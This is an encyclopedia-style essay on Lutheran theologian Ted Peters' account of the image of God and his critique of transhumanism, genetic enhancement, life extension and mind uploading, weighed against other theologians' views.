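# Ted Peters on the Image of God, Genetic Enhancement and Posthuman Beings

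## Peters, the image of God and the transhumanist proposal

Ted Peters (born 1941) is an American Lutheran theologian in Berkeley, California, who writes about what genetics and computing mean for the Christian teaching that God made human beings in his own image. He addresses this most directly in his 2018 article *Imago Dei, DNA, and the Transhuman Way* (*imago Dei* is Latin for "image of God"). He asks how transformable humans are, and whether genetic engineering or "cyborgization", the joining of human bodies to machines, might turn mortals into immortal gods. Peters answers that some accounts of the image are compatible with technological change, including the one that locates it in God's future, but that no enhancement will turn sinners into saints.

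### The image of God

The teaching that humans are made in the image of God rests on Genesis 1:26-27, where God resolves to make humankind "in our image", gives them dominion over fish, birds and cattle, and creates them male and female. The writer of Genesis does not explain what the image consists of. Theologians have since identified it with reason, conscience, the capacity for relationship, or the task of ruling the earth. Peters distinguishes five accounts of the image.

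Every human being has the image of God, however it is defined. Genesis 9:6 condemns the shedding of human blood because God made humankind in his image, and its reasoning does not depend on the victim's rank, strength or usefulness. Lumbreras (2022), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?*, notes that Christians have used the doctrine to justify the dignity of all human beings and to ground human rights, and that it also sets humanity apart from the rest of creation.

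Proposals to redesign the human species create problems for both uses. If the image is a trait such as intelligence, an engineer who raises the trait would seem to raise the image too, and people who stayed as they were would be worth less than their improved neighbours. If the image is whatever distinguishes humans from other creatures, a descendant who is no longer human might lack it altogether. How serious these worries are depends on which account of the image one holds. The Henry Center, a theological research centre, made the same point, that people who disagree about the doctrine will also disagree about the technology, when it asked a group of scholars *Can reflection on transhumanism help refine our understanding of the imago Dei?*

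Peters' opening question uses the word "gods", and in *Creating an AI Co-Creator?* (2023), published on the religion website Patheos, he distinguishes being a god from being godlike. Human beings are godlike from birth because they bear the divine image. They can become more godlike by growing in love and holiness, a process that Eastern Orthodox Christians call deification, or theosis. Peters thinks that when transhumanists speak of future humans as gods, they mean only that those humans will have more power. The subtitle of the 2018 article, "Moral enhancement and deification through technology?", draws on both the Orthodox and the transhumanist senses.

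### What transhumanists want

Transhumanism, or H+ for "Humanity Plus", is a movement to overcome the limits of the human body and mind through technology. In *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian* (2019), Peters takes his definitions from two transhumanist philosophers. Nick Bostrom's definition is broad enough to include a policy analyst who is worried about new technologies. He describes transhumanism as an interdisciplinary approach to the ethical, social and strategic issues that new technologies raise, especially those that might threaten the survival of civilisation or open the way to "overcoming fundamental human limitations".

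Max More goes much further. He uses "transhumanism" for philosophies of life that seek to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form through science and technology. He sees human nature as one point along an evolutionary path, neither perfect nor an end in itself, with no claim on our allegiance. By applying technology to ourselves, thoughtfully but boldly, he thinks we can become "something no longer accurately described as human". This is the version that gives a theologian something to argue with, because More denies outright that we are bound to respect the human form. Elsewhere, in a line that Peters quotes in *Religious Transhumanism Resources* (2022), More declares that it is time "to amend the human constitution".

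The "trans" in "transhumanism" refers to the transition to the posthuman, but transhumanists disagree about what the posthuman will be. Natasha Vita-More, another leading transhumanist, pictures a person who can exist in several media, including the physical world as a biological or semi-biological being, and who lives much longer than people do now. Bostrom lists specific conditions, which Peters reproduces in *H+ 2* (2022): a population above one trillion, life expectancy beyond 500 years, a large share of people with cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum, near-complete control by most people over their sensory input, and psychological suffering becoming rare. Bostrom also includes any change of comparable size, so he seems to regard each of these as momentous by itself. Yet a trillion people with ordinary bodies and minds would not be posthuman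 in More's sense. The theologian Anne Kull, whom Peters cites with approval, calls the posthuman an act of projection, a speculation about who we might become. Most of these accounts describe a being so altered, or so newly made, that it no longer counts as human in the present sense.

### Five technologies

Peters' readers meet several quite different techniques under the one heading, and the differences matter for the image of God.

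Genetic alteration changes the body's inherited instructions. Somatic changes affect one patient's cells and are not inherited, whereas germ-line changes affect eggs, sperm or early embryos and pass to later generations. The prospects Peters mentions include the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which may one day allow doctors to eliminate heritable diseases, and advances in fertility treatment that may let parents select the most intelligent embryos. Embryo selection determines which child is born without altering anyone's genes.

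Intelligence amplification (IA) means using technology to raise the intelligence of a living human being. Peters gives the example of a brain chip that provides immediate access to an encyclopedia or, better, to Wikipedia with daily updates by satellite. He doubts whether more information amounts to more intelligence. This doubt is reasonable, because a person with instant access to every article would still have to judge which ones to trust.

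With artificial intelligence, the thinking happens in a machine and no human being changes. Peters' everyday example is a robot that vacuums the carpet. Transhumanists expect a machine more intelligent than its makers to build a still more intelligent one, and so on, until machines control the further evolution of intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil calls this threshold the Singularity and expects it around 2045. "Superintelligence", the level beyond the threshold, could in principle come from building better machines or from amplifying human intelligence.

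Radical life extension keeps people alive in their own bodies. Its best-known advocate, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, wants to repair the damage that accumulates with age, so that people would die only of what kills the young today, such as accidents, suicide and homicide. He uses the term "longevity escape velocity" for the pace at which treatments improve faster than their users age, and he expects the average person eventually to live at least 1,000 years. Peters takes this seriously and cites the biologist Thomas Kirkwood, who attributes ageing to a lifelong build-up of molecular and cellular faults and finds plenty of evidence that researchers can intervene in its causes. Kirkwood's remark supports the possibility of slower ageing, but falls far short of supporting a 1,000-year lifespan. Peters notes that de Grey hesitates to call himself a transhumanist because he aims to improve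 the human beings we already are.

Cybernetic immortality would preserve a person without the body. Technicians would scan the salient details of a brain and recreate them in a powerful computer, where the person's memories, skills and personality would carry on. This procedure, called whole brain emulation or uploading, rests on the philosophical assumption that a mind is a pattern of information that can run on any suitable hardware. Even those who accept the assumption disagree about whether the result would be human. Kurzweil insists that future machines "will be human even if they are not biological". The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Peters quotes in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity* (2024), says of the bodiless mind that it "would be hardly human: it will have become an AI". Uploading would let a human being go on living if Kurzweil is right, but would produce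 a different kind of being if Moravec is. In that case, whether an uploaded mind bears God's image is a question about artificial intelligence, and conclusions about long-lived humans would not help answer it.

### A public theologian

Peters is a systematic theologian, meaning that he tries to set out Christian belief as a connected whole. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) records a professorship from 1978 at Pacific Lutheran Theological Seminary and the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley. He also co-edits *Theology and Science*, which published the 2018 article.

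Peters came to the subject of enhancement through genetics. In his 2023 Patheos piece, he recalls partnering with Philip Hefner in the early 1990s on a grant from the US National Institutes of Health to monitor the theological and ethical implications of the Human Genome Project, the effort to map and sequence human DNA. Hefner, a fellow Lutheran who taught in Chicago, described the human being as God's "created co-creator", a creature who shares in God's continuing work of creation. This idea recurs throughout Peters's later writing on technology. The Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences in Berkeley ran the study. Its account, *Human Genome Project*, names Peters and the physicist and theologian Robert Russell as leaders and mentions six conferences in the United States and Europe. Peters later sat on the ethics advisory board of the biotechnology company Geron and, for ten years,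 on a standards group at California's public stem-cell agency.

Peters calls his work public theology, which he defines as theology "conceived in the church, reflected on critically in the academy", and then worked into the wider culture for that culture's benefit. In later versions he speaks of the common good. In *H+ 2* he gives the public theologian two main jobs, "discourse clarification and worldview construction". Discourse clarification means sorting out what people are talking about, for example whether the future they hope for is one they can make or one that only God can bring. Worldview construction means offering a picture of the world in which the clarified ideas have a place.

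Peters saw early that a theologian would have difficulty persuading a secular audience. In *Techno-Secularism, Religion, and the Created Co-Creator* (2005), he asks how a prophet from Jerusalem can make himself understood in Athens, and answers that he must speak from inside the city. The theologian Langdon Gilkey wanted science and faith to keep to separate languages, and Peters asks why a secular listener would then heed a theologian's warning. The same question applies to Peters. A secular engineer can follow him when he says that clever people do wicked things, but has much less reason to accept that divine grace is the only cure.

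Peters entered the argument because he regards transhumanism as a competitor. In 2019 he describes it as already a religion, with a purpose at work in evolution, a doctrine of progress, trust in the saving power of intelligence and a vision of immortal posthumans at the end. He draws on the theologian Paul Tillich, who saw religion as "the substance of culture". That definition is so wide that it would cover almost any ambitious movement, and Peters grants in 2024 that the architects of transhumanism meant it to be secular and even anti-religious. He is more convincing when he makes the narrower observation that transhumanists promise transformation and release from death, as churches have long done.

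### The writings in order

Peters wrote about genetics and human nature for a general audience in *Playing God? Genetic Determinism and Human Freedom* (1997, second edition 2002). According to *The Person in Light of Human Genetics*, Counterbalance's summary of his views, he rejects the idea that DNA is sacred but is wary of germ-line therapy, whose long-term effects are unknown. In his 2005 *Zygon* article, he extended his argument from genes to technology in general, counting science and technology among the things that constitute human beings as God's image. He contributed the chapter "Can We Enhance the Imago Dei?" to a 2010 volume on human identity edited by Nancey Murphy and Christopher Knight, and in 2011 gave a lecture with the same title on genetic alteration, nanotechnology and transhumanism.

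The 2018 article brought these lines together under the question about mortals and gods. In the 2019 article, the most combative of the series, published in the Polish-based journal *Scientia et Fides*, Peters warns against expecting salvation from intelligence. He edited *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics* (2022) with Arvin Gouw and Brian Patrick Green after the three were puzzled to notice believers joining a movement the editors had taken for a rival. A Mormon, a Buddhist, a Unitarian Universalist and an evangelical Christian write in favour, and a Jewish scholar and a Lutheran write against. Peters is friendlier in his second *Scientia et Fides* article (2024), where he asks on what terms Christians could adopt transhumanist aims and prefers the name "Transhumanist Christianity" because it keeps Christianity as the noun. In *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence,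 Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity* (2025), in the journal *Religions*, he turns from altered humans to machines and asks whether a machine could ever become a self to whom we owe dignity.

Peters's tone changed less between 2019 and 2024 than it seems, because he had for some time combined sympathy for transhumanism with criticism of it. Since 2014 he has served on the board of the Brighter Brains Institute, a charity directed by Hank Pellissier, whom he presents in the 2019 article as an example of a compassionate transhumanist. In a 2020 statement, Peters called himself "a transhumanist sympathizer who incorporates H+ with a critical eye". He applauded the hope for a better future and the work towards it, but objected to the belief that technology can overcome every human ill. Some colleagues find even this position too sympathetic. In *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?*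 Peters quotes the theologian Celia Deane-Drummond, who describes herself as "rather more wary of the slide from enhancement to transhumanism" than he is. He replies that Christians should board the transhumanist train and know when to get off.

It is harder to say where enhancement should stop, and Peters's own statements suggest different answers. In 2005 he wrote that Christian ethics is based on God's promise of something new, not on preserving what we have inherited in its unredeemed state. In 2019 he wrote that belonging to the species *Homo sapiens* is "plenty good enough".

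## Five accounts of the image, and why Peters looks to the future

Peters's view of the image of God determines how much alteration he can accept. In the abstract of the 2018 article, he lists five models of the image: rationality, morality, relationality, prolepsis and the created co-creator. Most surveys list three. The Henry Center sorts definitions into capacities, relations and functions, and a biologist writing in the same series calls them the "three Rs" of rationality, relationship and regency (ruling the earth on God's behalf). Peters in effect splits capacities into rationality and morality, replaces ruling with creating, and adds prolepsis, which locates the image in the future.

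### Reason and conscience

The rational and moral models are usually substance-based, meaning they treat the image as a trait or capacity people possess. The rational model is most closely associated with the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Søes explains in *Image of God (Imago Dei)* that Aquinas held that people bear God's image because they have an intellectual soul, and that they resemble God most when they know and love him. This view explains how humans differ from other animals and how a creature could know God at all. It also covers everyone, because Aquinas held that every rational soul has the image by nature, which he distinguished from the image by grace in the righteous and the image by glory in those who see God.

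Locating the image in reason is a problem because it allows some beings to be ranked above others. Aquinas himself thought that angels bear the image more perfectly than humans because their intellects are superior. In *Humans Created According to the Imago Dei*, Fergusson (2013) notes that the assumption that men had more reason than women led to the claim that men represent God more fully. He adds that recent biblical scholars tend not to read Genesis 1:26-27 as a statement about the mind, since the Hebrew writers did not divide a person into soul and body as Greek thinkers did.

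The moral model comes in two versions. Emmanuel, in *Reconciling Imago Dei with Transhumanism?*, describes this item on Peters's list as the ability to tell good from evil, which is a capacity like reason. In Martin Luther's more demanding version, the image was the righteous life that Adam lived before the fall, content with God's grace, and sin destroyed it completely. The New Testament letter to the Colossians gives a moral reading good support by speaking of people renewed in their Creator's image and then urging compassion, kindness and forgiveness. But Luther's version is hard to reconcile with Genesis 9:6, since an image that sin had already destroyed could hardly be a reason to forbid murder. Peters, a Lutheran, agrees with Luther that nobody now has the image in full, but rejects the idea that a perfect Adam once had it.

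### Relation and creation

Karl Barth, the Swiss Protestant theologian, located the image in relationship rather than in a trait. He argued that a human being exists as an "I" facing a "Thou", and that this reflects the relations among Father, Son and Spirit within God. He relied on the grammar of Genesis 1:27, reading "male and female he created them" as an explanation of the words about the image. Noreen Herzfeld, a computer scientist and theologian whom Emmanuel discusses, also favours this relational account. Its great attraction is that a newborn, or a man with advanced dementia, can be loved and addressed without passing any test of intellect. Fergusson grants that the account fits the rest of the Bible, where God speaks and people answer. But he objects that the Hebrew text gives little reason to find a Trinity in it, and that a theologian who concentrates on the encounter with God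 may lose sight of human ties to other creatures.

Hefner told Peters in the 2023 Patheos interview that he coined "created co-creator" in the early 1980s, when he had to fit the doctrine of human beings into a chapter on creation. In 2005 Peters explained the two parts of the phrase. "Created" means that people owe their existence to a cosmic and biological history, and ultimately to God, and had no say in either. "Co-creator" means that they use their freedom to change the course of events and, through science and technology, of nature. Hefner also holds that humans' destiny is to bring about the future "most wholesome for the nature that has birthed us", where "nature" includes the human community and the ecosystem as well as our genes.

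In Genesis 1, God is creating the world when he says he will make humans in his image, so it is reasonable to look for the likeness in the ability to create. Hefner also thinks secular readers can partly agree with him if they take "created" to mean "produced by evolution". The philosopher Holmes Rolston denounced Hefner's idea in a public lecture as a threat to the environment. Hefner thought many such responses were mistaken, but the word "wholesome" places only a weak limit on permission to remake the earth.

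Hefner's model is partly substance-based, because creativity is a capacity. But Peters calls technological creation a vocation, and he quotes the theologian Anna Case-Winters, who describes the image as "not only a gift but also a calling". That puts the model closer to the functional accounts, such as that of the Old Testament scholar Gerhard von Rad, who saw humans as God's representatives, placed on earth to uphold his rule.

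### How the proleptic model works

In *An Exploration of Proleptic Ethics*, a chapter of his systematic theology *God: The World's Future*, Peters defines prolepsis as "the anticipation of future reality in a concrete pre-actualization of it", meaning that part of the future happens early. *The Futurist Theology of Ted Peters*, John King's review in Reading Religion of a study by Lauri Jäntti, compares prolepsis to a film preview. For Peters, prolepsis is something God does, and it doesn't depend on human prediction. Emmanuel's gloss, the ability to anticipate or predict the future, makes it sound like a human skill.

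Peters's argument begins with creation. He places God in the world's future, whereas many people picture God starting the world and the world then running forward. In a passage Franklin (2014) quotes, God is "constantly engaged in drawing the world out of nonbeing and into existence". Creation is therefore still going on, and God will complete it only at the end of history.

If the world is unfinished, so are the people in it. Peters denies that there was ever a perfect first couple. In *Ted Peters's proleptic theory of the creation of humankind in God's image*, Miyayo (1998) reports that Peters sees becoming human as a process, with the image as its goal after the resurrection. Peters writes that who we are depends on who we will be, so nobody can find out what a human being finally is by studying Adam, the genome, or people as they are now.

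Peters believes that people can know humanity's destination from Easter, because he regards the risen Jesus as the first instance of the humanity that God intends. He relies on 1 Corinthians 15:45-49, where Paul contrasts the first Adam, a man of dust, with Christ, the "last Adam", who is from heaven. Paul writes that people have borne the image of the first and will bear the image of the second. The future tense lets Peters identify the image with Christ himself and hold that other people share in it now by anticipation, and will share in it fully when God raises them from the dead, which no technology can do.

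Fergusson objects that for the writer of Genesis 1 the image is already given. This can be answered with an argument from Stanley Grenz, an evangelical theologian. According to First Things' *Grentz on Imago Dei*, he wanted Christians to read the opening chapters of Genesis from their fulfilment in Christ. Otherwise, he argued, the first Adam becomes the standard for the last Adam, Christ. This is a decision about how to read the Bible as a whole, so it will not persuade a reader who wants to know what the writer of Genesis meant. But Fergusson concedes that in the New Testament the image is more a promise than an original state.

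Scholars also disagree about what Paul meant. Søes reports that some, including James Dunn, think Paul calls Christ the image because Christ achieved true humanity where Adam failed. This is close to Peters's view. Søes prefers the view that Paul identified Christ with divine Wisdom, the pattern on which God made human beings. On that reading, the resurrection restores a created order, which is hard to reconcile with Peters's denial that humans were ever complete.

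Miyayo argues that Peters's method is inconsistent because Peters rejects the perfect Adam for lack of historical evidence, yet accepts the resurrection of Jesus in the faith that evidence will come with the new creation. The cases are not quite parallel, since biologists have found positive evidence against a perfect first couple. Still, Miyayo has found the model's weak point, because anyone who doubts that Jesus rose has no preview of the image, and the model offers no other way of knowing what the image is.

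### Futurum and adventus

Peters uses two Latin words for the future. *Futurum* is the future we make from the resources of the past, which people ordinarily call progress. *Adventus* is the future that only God can create. The two overlap. In the 2022 Patheos essay, Peters places *adventus* at the end of time but says it is also at work in every moment, freeing people from "the deterministic grip of past causes" so that they can make something new.

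A researcher who devises a new therapy gets her training, instruments and cell lines from the past. If the past also determined what she did with them, the therapy would be only the result of earlier causes. Peters believes that God keeps the next moment open, and that this openness allows her to be inventive. In his view, adventus therefore allows futurum, and technological progress depends on God even when the engineers are atheists.

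He asserts this more than he argues for it, and the essay leaves the full explanation for later. Many philosophers think that free choice is compatible with determinism, so they would see no gap for God to open. The distant future poses another difficulty, because cosmologists expect the universe to run down. Jäntti objects that Peters can reach his glorious future only by appealing to divine intervention. Peters could accept this, since that is what adventus means, but it leaves him with little scientific support for his hope that science and theology will one day converge.

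The German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg influenced much of this. King names him as the model for a God who acts from the future, and Peters cites him repeatedly in the ethics chapter, for instance on the state's task of pointing ahead to a kingdom of God distinct from itself. Peters's debt to Irenaeus, a second-century bishop whom cataloguers list among the subjects of the 2018 article, is harder to measure. Irenaeus taught that Adam was like a child, made to grow, and Peters's unfinished human resembles that child. Irenaeus also separated the image, which people have in body and soul and keep after the fall, from the likeness, which they acquire by receiving God's Spirit. The idea of a future image has an ancient precedent in Gregory of Nyssa. According to *The Imago Dei as an Eschatological Concept in Gregory of Nyssa*, he held that creation in the image points to a future existence in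 Christ.

### Is the image relational, and is it inborn?

For Peters, the image of God is the humanity of the risen Christ, and people come to have it through God's promise. Readers often call this account relational, and they are partly right, because without God's call and promise nobody would have the image, now or later. But relationality is only one of the five models Peters describes, and his own account differs from Barth's, in which human relationship is itself the likeness to God. Peters also expects the image to become something people possess. He writes of the dignity that goes with it: "Today dignity is conferred. Tomorrow it will be inherent."

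That sentence, which says God will give people the image at the resurrection, is hard to square with his 2023 statement that people have an "inborn divine image" and become more godlike as they grow in holiness. The tension also appears in the ethics chapter, whose first edition Peters dates to 1992. There he writes in one place of the image "within us", meaning the dominion that God gave the human race, and in another says that by the image he means Christ.

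Irenaeus offers a solution, if the inborn part is the image and the part that grows is the likeness. Mršić Felbar (2025), in *Eshatološka nada* ("Eschatological Hope"), similarly treats hope as the link between the image given at creation and its completion in glory, summed up as "already, not yet". Peters could adopt either solution without giving up much, but he would have to say what the inborn part is. If it is dominion or creativity, some people cannot exercise it, and the difficulties of the substance-based accounts return. He would be safer saying that every person is born under God's promise, although "inborn" is an odd word for a promise.

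### What protects people in the meantime

Peters's ethics chapter contains his best reply to the objection that a future image seems to offer little protection to someone who is being mistreated today. He uses dignity in the philosopher Immanuel Kant's sense, which requires us to treat each person as an end and never merely as a means, and he observes that much of the world does not do this. He argues that dignity begins as a gift. People come to feel their own worth because others love, honour or serve them. God has conferred worth on human beings by sacrificing for them in Christ, so believers must "impute Christness" to the poor and exploited, however little dignity their circumstances show. Lutherans understand forgiveness in the same way, holding that God counts sinners righteous before they are.

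If a person's worth rests on what God will make of her rather than on a trait, people cannot be ranked by worth. Peters contrasts this position with that of John Cobb and Charles Birch, who locate value in richness of experience and accept that people may therefore differ in intrinsic worth. He fears that a ruthless government could use such a ranking to decide whom to sacrifice in a shortage.

Two weaknesses remain. The first is that Peters says the oppressed "lack actual dignity", a claim an oppressor might welcome. The reply has to be that God has already conferred dignity on them, so other people can only honour or violate it. The second, more serious weakness is that Paul's promise that people will bear the image of the man of heaven concerns the resurrection of believers, as Søes reads it. Peters's argument gives a basis for everyone's present dignity only if all people will eventually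 bear that image.

### An edited woman with an implant

Suppose a woman's parents had doctors correct a disease-causing gene when she was an embryo, and at forty she receives a memory implant that lets her recall every page she has read. Aquinas would find the image of God in her unchanged, since she has the same kind of soul as her unedited brother. A cruder rationalist, who measured the image by mental performance, would rank her above her brother. Augustine might take more interest in the implant, because he saw a reflection of the Trinity in the mind's memory, intellect and will. But he valued these as powers for knowing God, and perfect recall of pages would not obviously help her do that.

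On the moral model, how she uses her memory matters, since it could make her a more reliable witness or help her hold grudges. Luther would still see her as a sinner, even with an excellent memory. A follower of Barth would say that God addresses her as before, and might ask whether she now pays more or less attention to other people.

On Hefner's model, the doctors and engineers were exercising the image when they treated her. They exercised it well if the result is wholesome for her and for the children who will inherit the edited gene without having had a say. On the proleptic model, she was not a finished human being with either her original genome or the corrected one, and she and her brother await the same resurrection. She lost none of the image through the editing and gained none from the implant.

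Peters finds the proleptic and co-creator models "particularly open to an alliance with technological transformation". In the proleptic model, God has not finished making human beings, so their inherited form is not sacred. In the co-creator model, humans are made to create, so technology is part of their calling. In 2005 Peters contrasted this view with that of the bioethicist Leon Kass, who wanted people to appreciate their finitude and hold back from some advances. Peters thought Kass came close to an ethic of doing nothing about suffering.

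Each model also supplies something the other lacks. A believer who held only the proleptic model might just wait for God, while Hefner's model alone would give him a duty to create but only a hazy idea of the purpose, unless he worked out what "wholesome" means. Peters follows Robert Russell in combining the two, so that technology should express God's promised future and help to achieve it, "even if in a very rudimentary way". A drug that relieves pain, for example, anticipates in a small way the new Jerusalem, where there will be no pain.

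Jäntti identifies a drawback of this alliance when he calls Peters's ethics situational and pragmatic, with no fixed norms. King thinks this wrongly suggests that Peters has dispensed with the Ten Commandments. Even so, a theologian who holds no inherited trait sacred cannot oppose an alteration merely because it is unnatural. He has to ask what it will do to the person and her neighbours, and may have to ask again for each new device.

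## Whether enhancement threatens or fulfils the image

Peters thinks that enhancement may greatly benefit people but cannot complete the image of God in them. On his proleptic account, altering an inherited trait neither damages nor perfects the image. He argues that a fault in the will keeps people from the image, and a cleverer person can have the same fault.

### The argument from sin and grace

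Peters argues this most fully in his 2019 and 2024 articles. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. The full image of God is the humanity of the risen Christ, in which people are at peace with God and their neighbours.
2. Sin keeps people from it. Sin is a fault in the will, and people who know what is right can still choose evil.
3. Enhancement gives people more intelligence, strength or years of life, but does not change what they will.
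4. Only God's grace can change the will.

Therefore enhancement cannot fulfil the image.

Peters's premise that enhancement does not change the will is meant for secular readers, who will not accept his view of grace on faith but can check this premise against experience. Readers who already believe that only grace changes the will do not need it. In a talk, *The Future of Transhumanism as a New Religious Movement*, he gives the examples of graffiti and computer viruses, which do no good and make other people miserable. Kurzweil says of viruses that well-meaning programmers will have to stay smarter than the people who write them, and Peters takes this as an admission that human nature will not change. He also cites his teacher Langdon Gilkey's view that every technical advance permits an equal advance in the power to destroy. "Equal" is too strong, since a vaccine adds far more to the power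 to heal than to the power to kill. But the argument requires only that clever people can go on choosing evil, which nobody disputes.

Peters accuses transhumanists of repeating Gnosticism, an ancient movement that, in the historian Jaroslav Pelikan's words, taught "the cosmic redemption of the spirit through knowledge". Gnostics blamed human misery on ignorance and waited for a redeemer to bring secret knowledge to the divine spark inside them. Peters compares intelligence to the spark and the Singularity to the redeemer. Early Christians replied that sin, not ignorance, estranges people from God, and Peters gives transhumanists the same reply.

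The comparison with Gnosticism fits uploading best, because people who want to escape their bodies share the Gnostics' low opinion of the body. It doesn't fit Aubrey de Grey well, because he wants to repair and keep the body. In *Religious Transhumanism 9* (2023), on Patheos, Peters makes a different charge, that transhumanism is "inescapably Pelagian". Pelagius, an early fifth-century monk, taught that people could obey God by their own effort. This charge fits the movement better, because de Grey and Kurzweil both expect humans to defeat death without God's help.

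Peters says that transhumanists value intelligence most, whereas he values love more. He argues that a more intelligent person can do more harm, while more love brings more compassion and peace at any level of intelligence. Some transhumanists agree. Peters recalls meeting Jim Ledford, a Christian transhumanist who put love first and, in Peters's paraphrase, thought a stupid lover better than an intelligent warmonger. But Peters overstates his case. Many of the doctors who harmed their patients by bleeding them cared about them. Love gives people a reason to help, but they also have to know how, which is presumably why Peters supports medical research.

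### Gene editing, long life and uploading

Peters is most favourable to gene editing. In *Should CRISPR Scientists Play God?* (2017), he compares bioethicists to drivers at a traffic light. Some see green and speed up, while others see red and stop. He recommends treating the light as yellow by looking both ways and driving on, and he applies this to germ-line as well as somatic changes. Peters counts creativity as part of the image of God, so he reasons that researchers who use CRISPR to improve health are expressing that image. By April 2019, after twin girls with edited genomes had been born in China, he wrote in *When Do We Edit the Human Genome?* that the question was no longer "if" but "when".

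Peters worries about what people will do with the technique. In *Improving our DNA*, he reports that religious ethicists fear an ideal of the "perfect child" will oppress children who fall short of it. In *Proleptic Ethics vs. Stop Sign Ethics* (2007), he expects enhancement to widen the gap between the "genrich", whose families can afford a genetic engineer, and the "genpoor".

Peters's 2007 rule on life extension is to "affirm life extension without expecting immortality". The scientists he followed then thought a lifespan of 120 years was a reasonable hope. Peters would welcome the extra healthy years, but he understands eternal life as a new relationship with God, which extra years do not provide. In his view, endless life without grace would make the fallen state permanent. In the 2018 article, as quoted by a biologist for the Henry Center, he writes that the transhumanist vision would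 "give corruption an everlasting license". In 2024 he calls such endless life "an unredeemed immortality".

This objection works against treating long life as salvation, but it is weak against long life itself. People who received de Grey's treatment would still die in accidents, and God could forgive a woman of nine hundred as readily as one of ninety. The social danger is easier to see, because death has ended many tyrannies that nothing else had ended, and a dictator could afford treatment that might prolong his rule.

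Peters and Noreen Herzfeld also doubt that a human being could exist without a body, and that anyone should want to. Christians hope for the resurrection of the body, whereas an uploaded mind would last only as long as someone kept paying for its electricity. Leaving the body might not free the will from wicked desires either. When Peters asked a listener at his talk whether Kurzweil expected such desires to disappear with the body, the listener answered that uploaded minds, if they were anything like biological ones, would have plenty of opportunity to be nasty to each other.

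In 2024 Peters sets three conditions for a Christian theology of technology:

1. Christians should thank God for making human beings creative, which he expects will discourage them from idolising their inventions.
2. They should treat technology only as a means to religious ends.
3. They should be realistic about sin and rely on God's grace for salvation.

To support the second condition, Peters notes that even Bostrom, in a proposal for making superintelligence safe, writes that "we would try to give the AI a goal". This shows what Bostrom intends, but it hardly proves that a machine could never form its own goal. The conditions also do little to help people choose between technologies. Parents who were thankful, devout and realistic about sin could still wonder whether to edit an embryo for height.

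### Is altering the genome or the body wrong in itself?

Some religious critics would permit much less enhancement than Peters. Section 91 of *Communion and Stewardship*, a Vatican study of the image of God, condemns as "radically immoral" any change to human genetic identity that produces a less than human being. It calls engineering a superhuman with new spiritual faculties "unthinkable", because humans do not make the soul. Under the same section, a person's uniqueness, which comes partly from his biogenetic characteristics, may not be used as a means of improving some of those characteristics. Peters summarises the section as a ban on changing our inherited genetic identity. His summary is broader than the condemnation of producing subhuman beings, but the statement about improvement does seem to rule out much of what transhumanists want.

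Peters opens *Playing God?* by asking whether DNA is sacred. He argues that the phrase "playing God" has very little meaning for a theologian and that people mostly use it to tell researchers to stop. In an interview with Counterbalance, he says DNA is not sacred. He calls our DNA "sort of an accident of evolution", with four or five thousand genes that cause disease, and thinks God could probably have designed it better. He believes people have a responsibility to alter it if doing so can relieve suffering, though he does not propose putting eyes on the ends of fingers. In *Is DNA the Essence of Life?*, he borrows theologian Ronald Cole-Turner's argument, which questions why cutting DNA should be more sacrilegious than cutting living tissue in surgery.

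His 2007 article contains a more detailed argument, aimed at an earlier Vatican instruction, *Donum Vitae* (1987). Peters reads it as teaching that a new person begins when egg and sperm form a unique genome, and he gives three biological reasons for doubt:

- Identical twins share a genome and are two people.
- A chimera, which forms when two embryos fuse in the womb, is one person with two genomes.
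- By the estimates he cites, the mother's body loses between 50 and 80 per cent of naturally fertilised eggs before they implant, so God would be creating most souls for embryos that never develop.

The twins and chimeras show that a genome and a person are different things. They do not refute section 91, which says only that biogenetic characteristics constitute a person's uniqueness "in part".

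The Jewish scholar Hava Tirosh-Samuelson rejects transhumanism on different grounds. She objects that its supporters plan to make the human species obsolete, as though biological humanity were so flawed that it had no right to exist. She also thinks that people who want to live without bodies fail to appreciate a gift from God. Peters calls her perhaps the harshest critic, but he agrees with much of this, since he also opposes replacing humans and wants to keep the body. Her argument is strong against Max More, who says human nature has no claim on our allegiance. It has much less force against a doctor who corrects a gene for cystic fibrosis, because the patient remains as human as before.

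Wesley Smith, writing in *First Things* in 2022, declares Christian transhumanism impossible. He argues that transhumanists are materialists who expect to achieve immortality themselves, while Christians believe in God and receive eternal life as a mercy. Smith shows that these beliefs conflict, but not that altering a body is wrong, so a Christian could accept his argument and still have her embryos edited.

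Peters largely endorses a middle position, the "moderate" transhumanism of Benedikt Göcke, a philosopher at Bochum in Germany. Göcke would allow scientists to increase the capacities that human beings already have, provided that people remain free and autonomous moral agents, but not to replace humans with posthumans. Peters objects, however, that Göcke pays too little attention to sin.

It is hard to say when increasing a human capacity produces something other than human. In 2007 Peters judged that intelligence amplification, as then imagined, would not change human nature, because it would give existing human beings better tools. He left open whether the Singularity would change it. He also doubted that anyone could draw a firm line between therapy and enhancement, and quoted the World Council of Churches, which had observed in 1982 that correcting mental deficiency can gradually turn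 into raising intelligence without a noticeable boundary. He advised "skeptical caution" about enhancements that might take people beyond human personhood. This advice is sensible, but people who follow it could still disagree about almost any particular device.

### Can technology carry grace?

Other Christians think Peters separates God's work too sharply from the engineer's. Cole-Turner agrees that Christians hope for more than nature or technology can produce. But he argues that God's transforming presence always reaches people through created things, so nature and grace may be working together when technology transforms someone. Micah Redding, who speaks for the Christian Transhumanist Association, sees technology as an outworking of the image of God and thinks it may have a role in God's plan of redemption. Lincoln Cannon goes further, defending a Mormon transhumanism that stands for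 the idea that "humanity should learn how to be God". Mormons already believe in an embodied God and in human beings who become divine.

Peters replies that technology is only a tool, and that any attempt at salvation begun by humans will fail. To explain deification, he draws on the Lutheran Robert Jenson, who describes the great transformation as "our entry into the life of the triune God". He also quotes the Orthodox theologian Brandon Gallaher, who condemns the "Luciferian fantasies" of people who would make themselves gods. Peters concludes that theologians in both East and West are unlikely to accept technology as a means to deification. This is a broad forecast to base on two theologians, and Cole-Turner comes close to being an exception.

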